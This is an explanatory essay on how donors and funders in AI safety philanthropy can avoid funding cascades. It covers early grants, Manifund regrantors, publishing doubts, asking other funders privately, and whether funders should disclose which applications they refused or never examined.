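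Suppose a donor gives $50,000 to each of ten projects, two of which are strong. A year later, a large funder reviews the projects' results and chooses to support both strong projects and one weak one. The donor's $500,000 has helped the funder find the two strong projects and avoid seven weak ones. If the funder instead treats every small grant as an endorsement and supports all ten, it funds eight weak projects and wastes the information the donor's grants produced. The donor should therefore tell the funder how each project went and what doubts remain, as well as which projects received grants.

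In 2026, someone who works on AI safety communications and policy made a broader case for early giving. They expected the new AI fortunes to reach the field slowly, and thought the largest funders would at first choose among existing organizations. Flexible donors could therefore help create those organizations now. Some could also fund work that other donors can't, such as political campaigning, where donations aren't tax-deductible, or a watchdog that has to avoid money connected with AI companies.

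The author was confident that donors should give earlier but less sure how much difference it would make. If a large funder would have backed the same project six months later, the early donor has paid for only six months of work. If the expected fortunes don't arrive, the donor may have started organizations that nobody can sustain. Small donors also face adverse selection, since better-informed funders may already have turned a project down. They can help most where they know the founder or the subject well, and where a failed project would do little harm beyond losing the grant money.

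The same author suggested that large funders repay early donors when the funders decide to expand a project. Lightcone Commons has a version of this. If someone with a direct-grant budget gives a project $10,000 immediately, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to the project goes back into that person's budget. That person can then take another risk, and the project doesn't have to wait for the round. But the repayment rewards people for guessing what the evaluators will like. A donor who wants to find neglected projects has to accept that some good choices won't be repaid.

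### Manifund and public reasons

On Manifund, donors can give budgets to "regrantors", individuals who decide which projects to support. This reduces the risk that one institution's blind spot will affect every funding decision. Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000, and it can pay within days. This makes it suitable for first grants, though a grant may be based on one person's brief investigation.

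Manifund also publishes its grants and discussions, which can help later donors divide the work of evaluating a project. A regrantor might write that she had worked with the founder for two years and trusted him, but couldn't judge his research plan. The next donor would know to ask an expert about the plan. If she named the adviser who had persuaded her, the next donor could ask somebody else.

A donor can follow a lead funder's grant and still publish their doubts about it. In the cascade model, copying was often each donor's best choice, and the harm came from donors hiding their own opinions. A donor might write, "I would have refused this grant, but I'm giving $20,000 because I think Coefficient knows the founder better than I do." This way, the organization still gets the money and the next donor learns about the doubt.

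Publicity also has drawbacks. A regrantor may praise a founder openly but mention a worry only in private, so the public record can make a project look better than the regrantor thinks it is. The first public comment can influence everyone who reads it, so regrantors may copy each other even though they are free to decide independently.

EA Funds promises quarterly reports on what its Transformative AI Fund supports and why. A later donor could use them to check whether the fund's reasons for a grant still apply. For example, if a grant depended on a planned partnership that later fell through, the donor could consider whether the grant still made sense.

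### Forming a view before asking

Founders often hear, "Why hasn't someone else funded you already?" A commenter on a proposal for a shared funding network had heard that this question was stopping new projects without connections from getting started. If every donor starts with this question, they can all end up waiting for one another.

Before looking up an organization's funders, a donor can read its proposal, speak to the founder, and write down how much they would give and a rough probability that the organization is strong. A donor who already knew about the grant might let it influence their reading of the proposal and then count it again as separate evidence.

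Assessing an organization before learning who funds it takes a few hours and isn't always possible. Many donors first hear of an organization because someone funded it, and founders usually mention their backers early. A foundation can get around this by having one employee remove funders' names before another reads the proposal. An individual donor will often have to settle for asking an expert who doesn't know about the grant.

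The next step is to ask the other funders privately. David Manheim found that when a donor they know asks, most funders will say whether they refused someone, and often why. It helps to ask whether anyone properly examined the proposal, whether the staff or the person providing the money made the decision, and whose advice they relied on. It also helps to ask what would change the funder's mind, because the founder may since have fixed the problem. Asking privately protects confidential information, but it favors donors with good connections and takes time. If ten donors each asked the same funder about 200 applicants, its staff would have 2,000 questions to answer.

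### Saying what nobody evaluated

Funders could avoid some of those questions by publishing more about how they handle applications. ACX Grants, which covers many subjects besides AI safety, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the other applicants had great ideas but were turned down because of a lack of money, conflicts of interest, or because evaluators couldn't investigate deeply enough. A rejected founder can show this to another donor. It makes any one refusal less damaging, though it doesn't reveal which reason applied to that founder.

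Larks wanted Open Philanthropy to publicize what it doesn't evaluate, which would help other donors but could hurt some applicants. Suppose each of 100 organizations has a 20% chance of being strong, and a funder examines 30 and supports six. If it publishes only its grants, the chance for each of the other 94 falls to about 17%. If it also lists the 70 it never examined, their chance returns to 20%. But everyone can then work out which 24 it refused, and the chance for each of those falls to 10%.

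This brings back the LTFF's worry, described by Linch Zhang, that other funders would copy published refusals. The risk is greatest when a funder publishes only a list of names. If a second funder copies a refusal without examining the organization, a third may think both found something wrong. Many real reasons are confidential, but publishing a reason makes this mistake less likely. Few donors would copy a refusal if the reason given was "Nobody on our staff understands this field", and they could check a claim that the proposed research wasn't new.

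Secrecy doesn't prevent copying either. Some funders distrusted projects simply because they had no LTFF grant, and other donors backed projects that they wrongly expected the LTFF to fund. Neither group knew what the LTFF had decided, so they copied their guesses. There is no case on record of a published AI safety refusal starting a cascade, but funders have published so few refusals that this is weak evidence that it wouldn't happen.

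A funder could publish only totals, such as how many applications it received, how many it examined closely, and how many it refused for lack of money. Outsiders could then judge how much an average refusal meant without learning who had been refused. The funder could also tell each applicant whether it had examined their proposal and let them decide whether to share this. Founders whose proposals nobody had read could then prove it, but this wouldn't protect everyone, because donors might become suspicious of founders who kept quiet.
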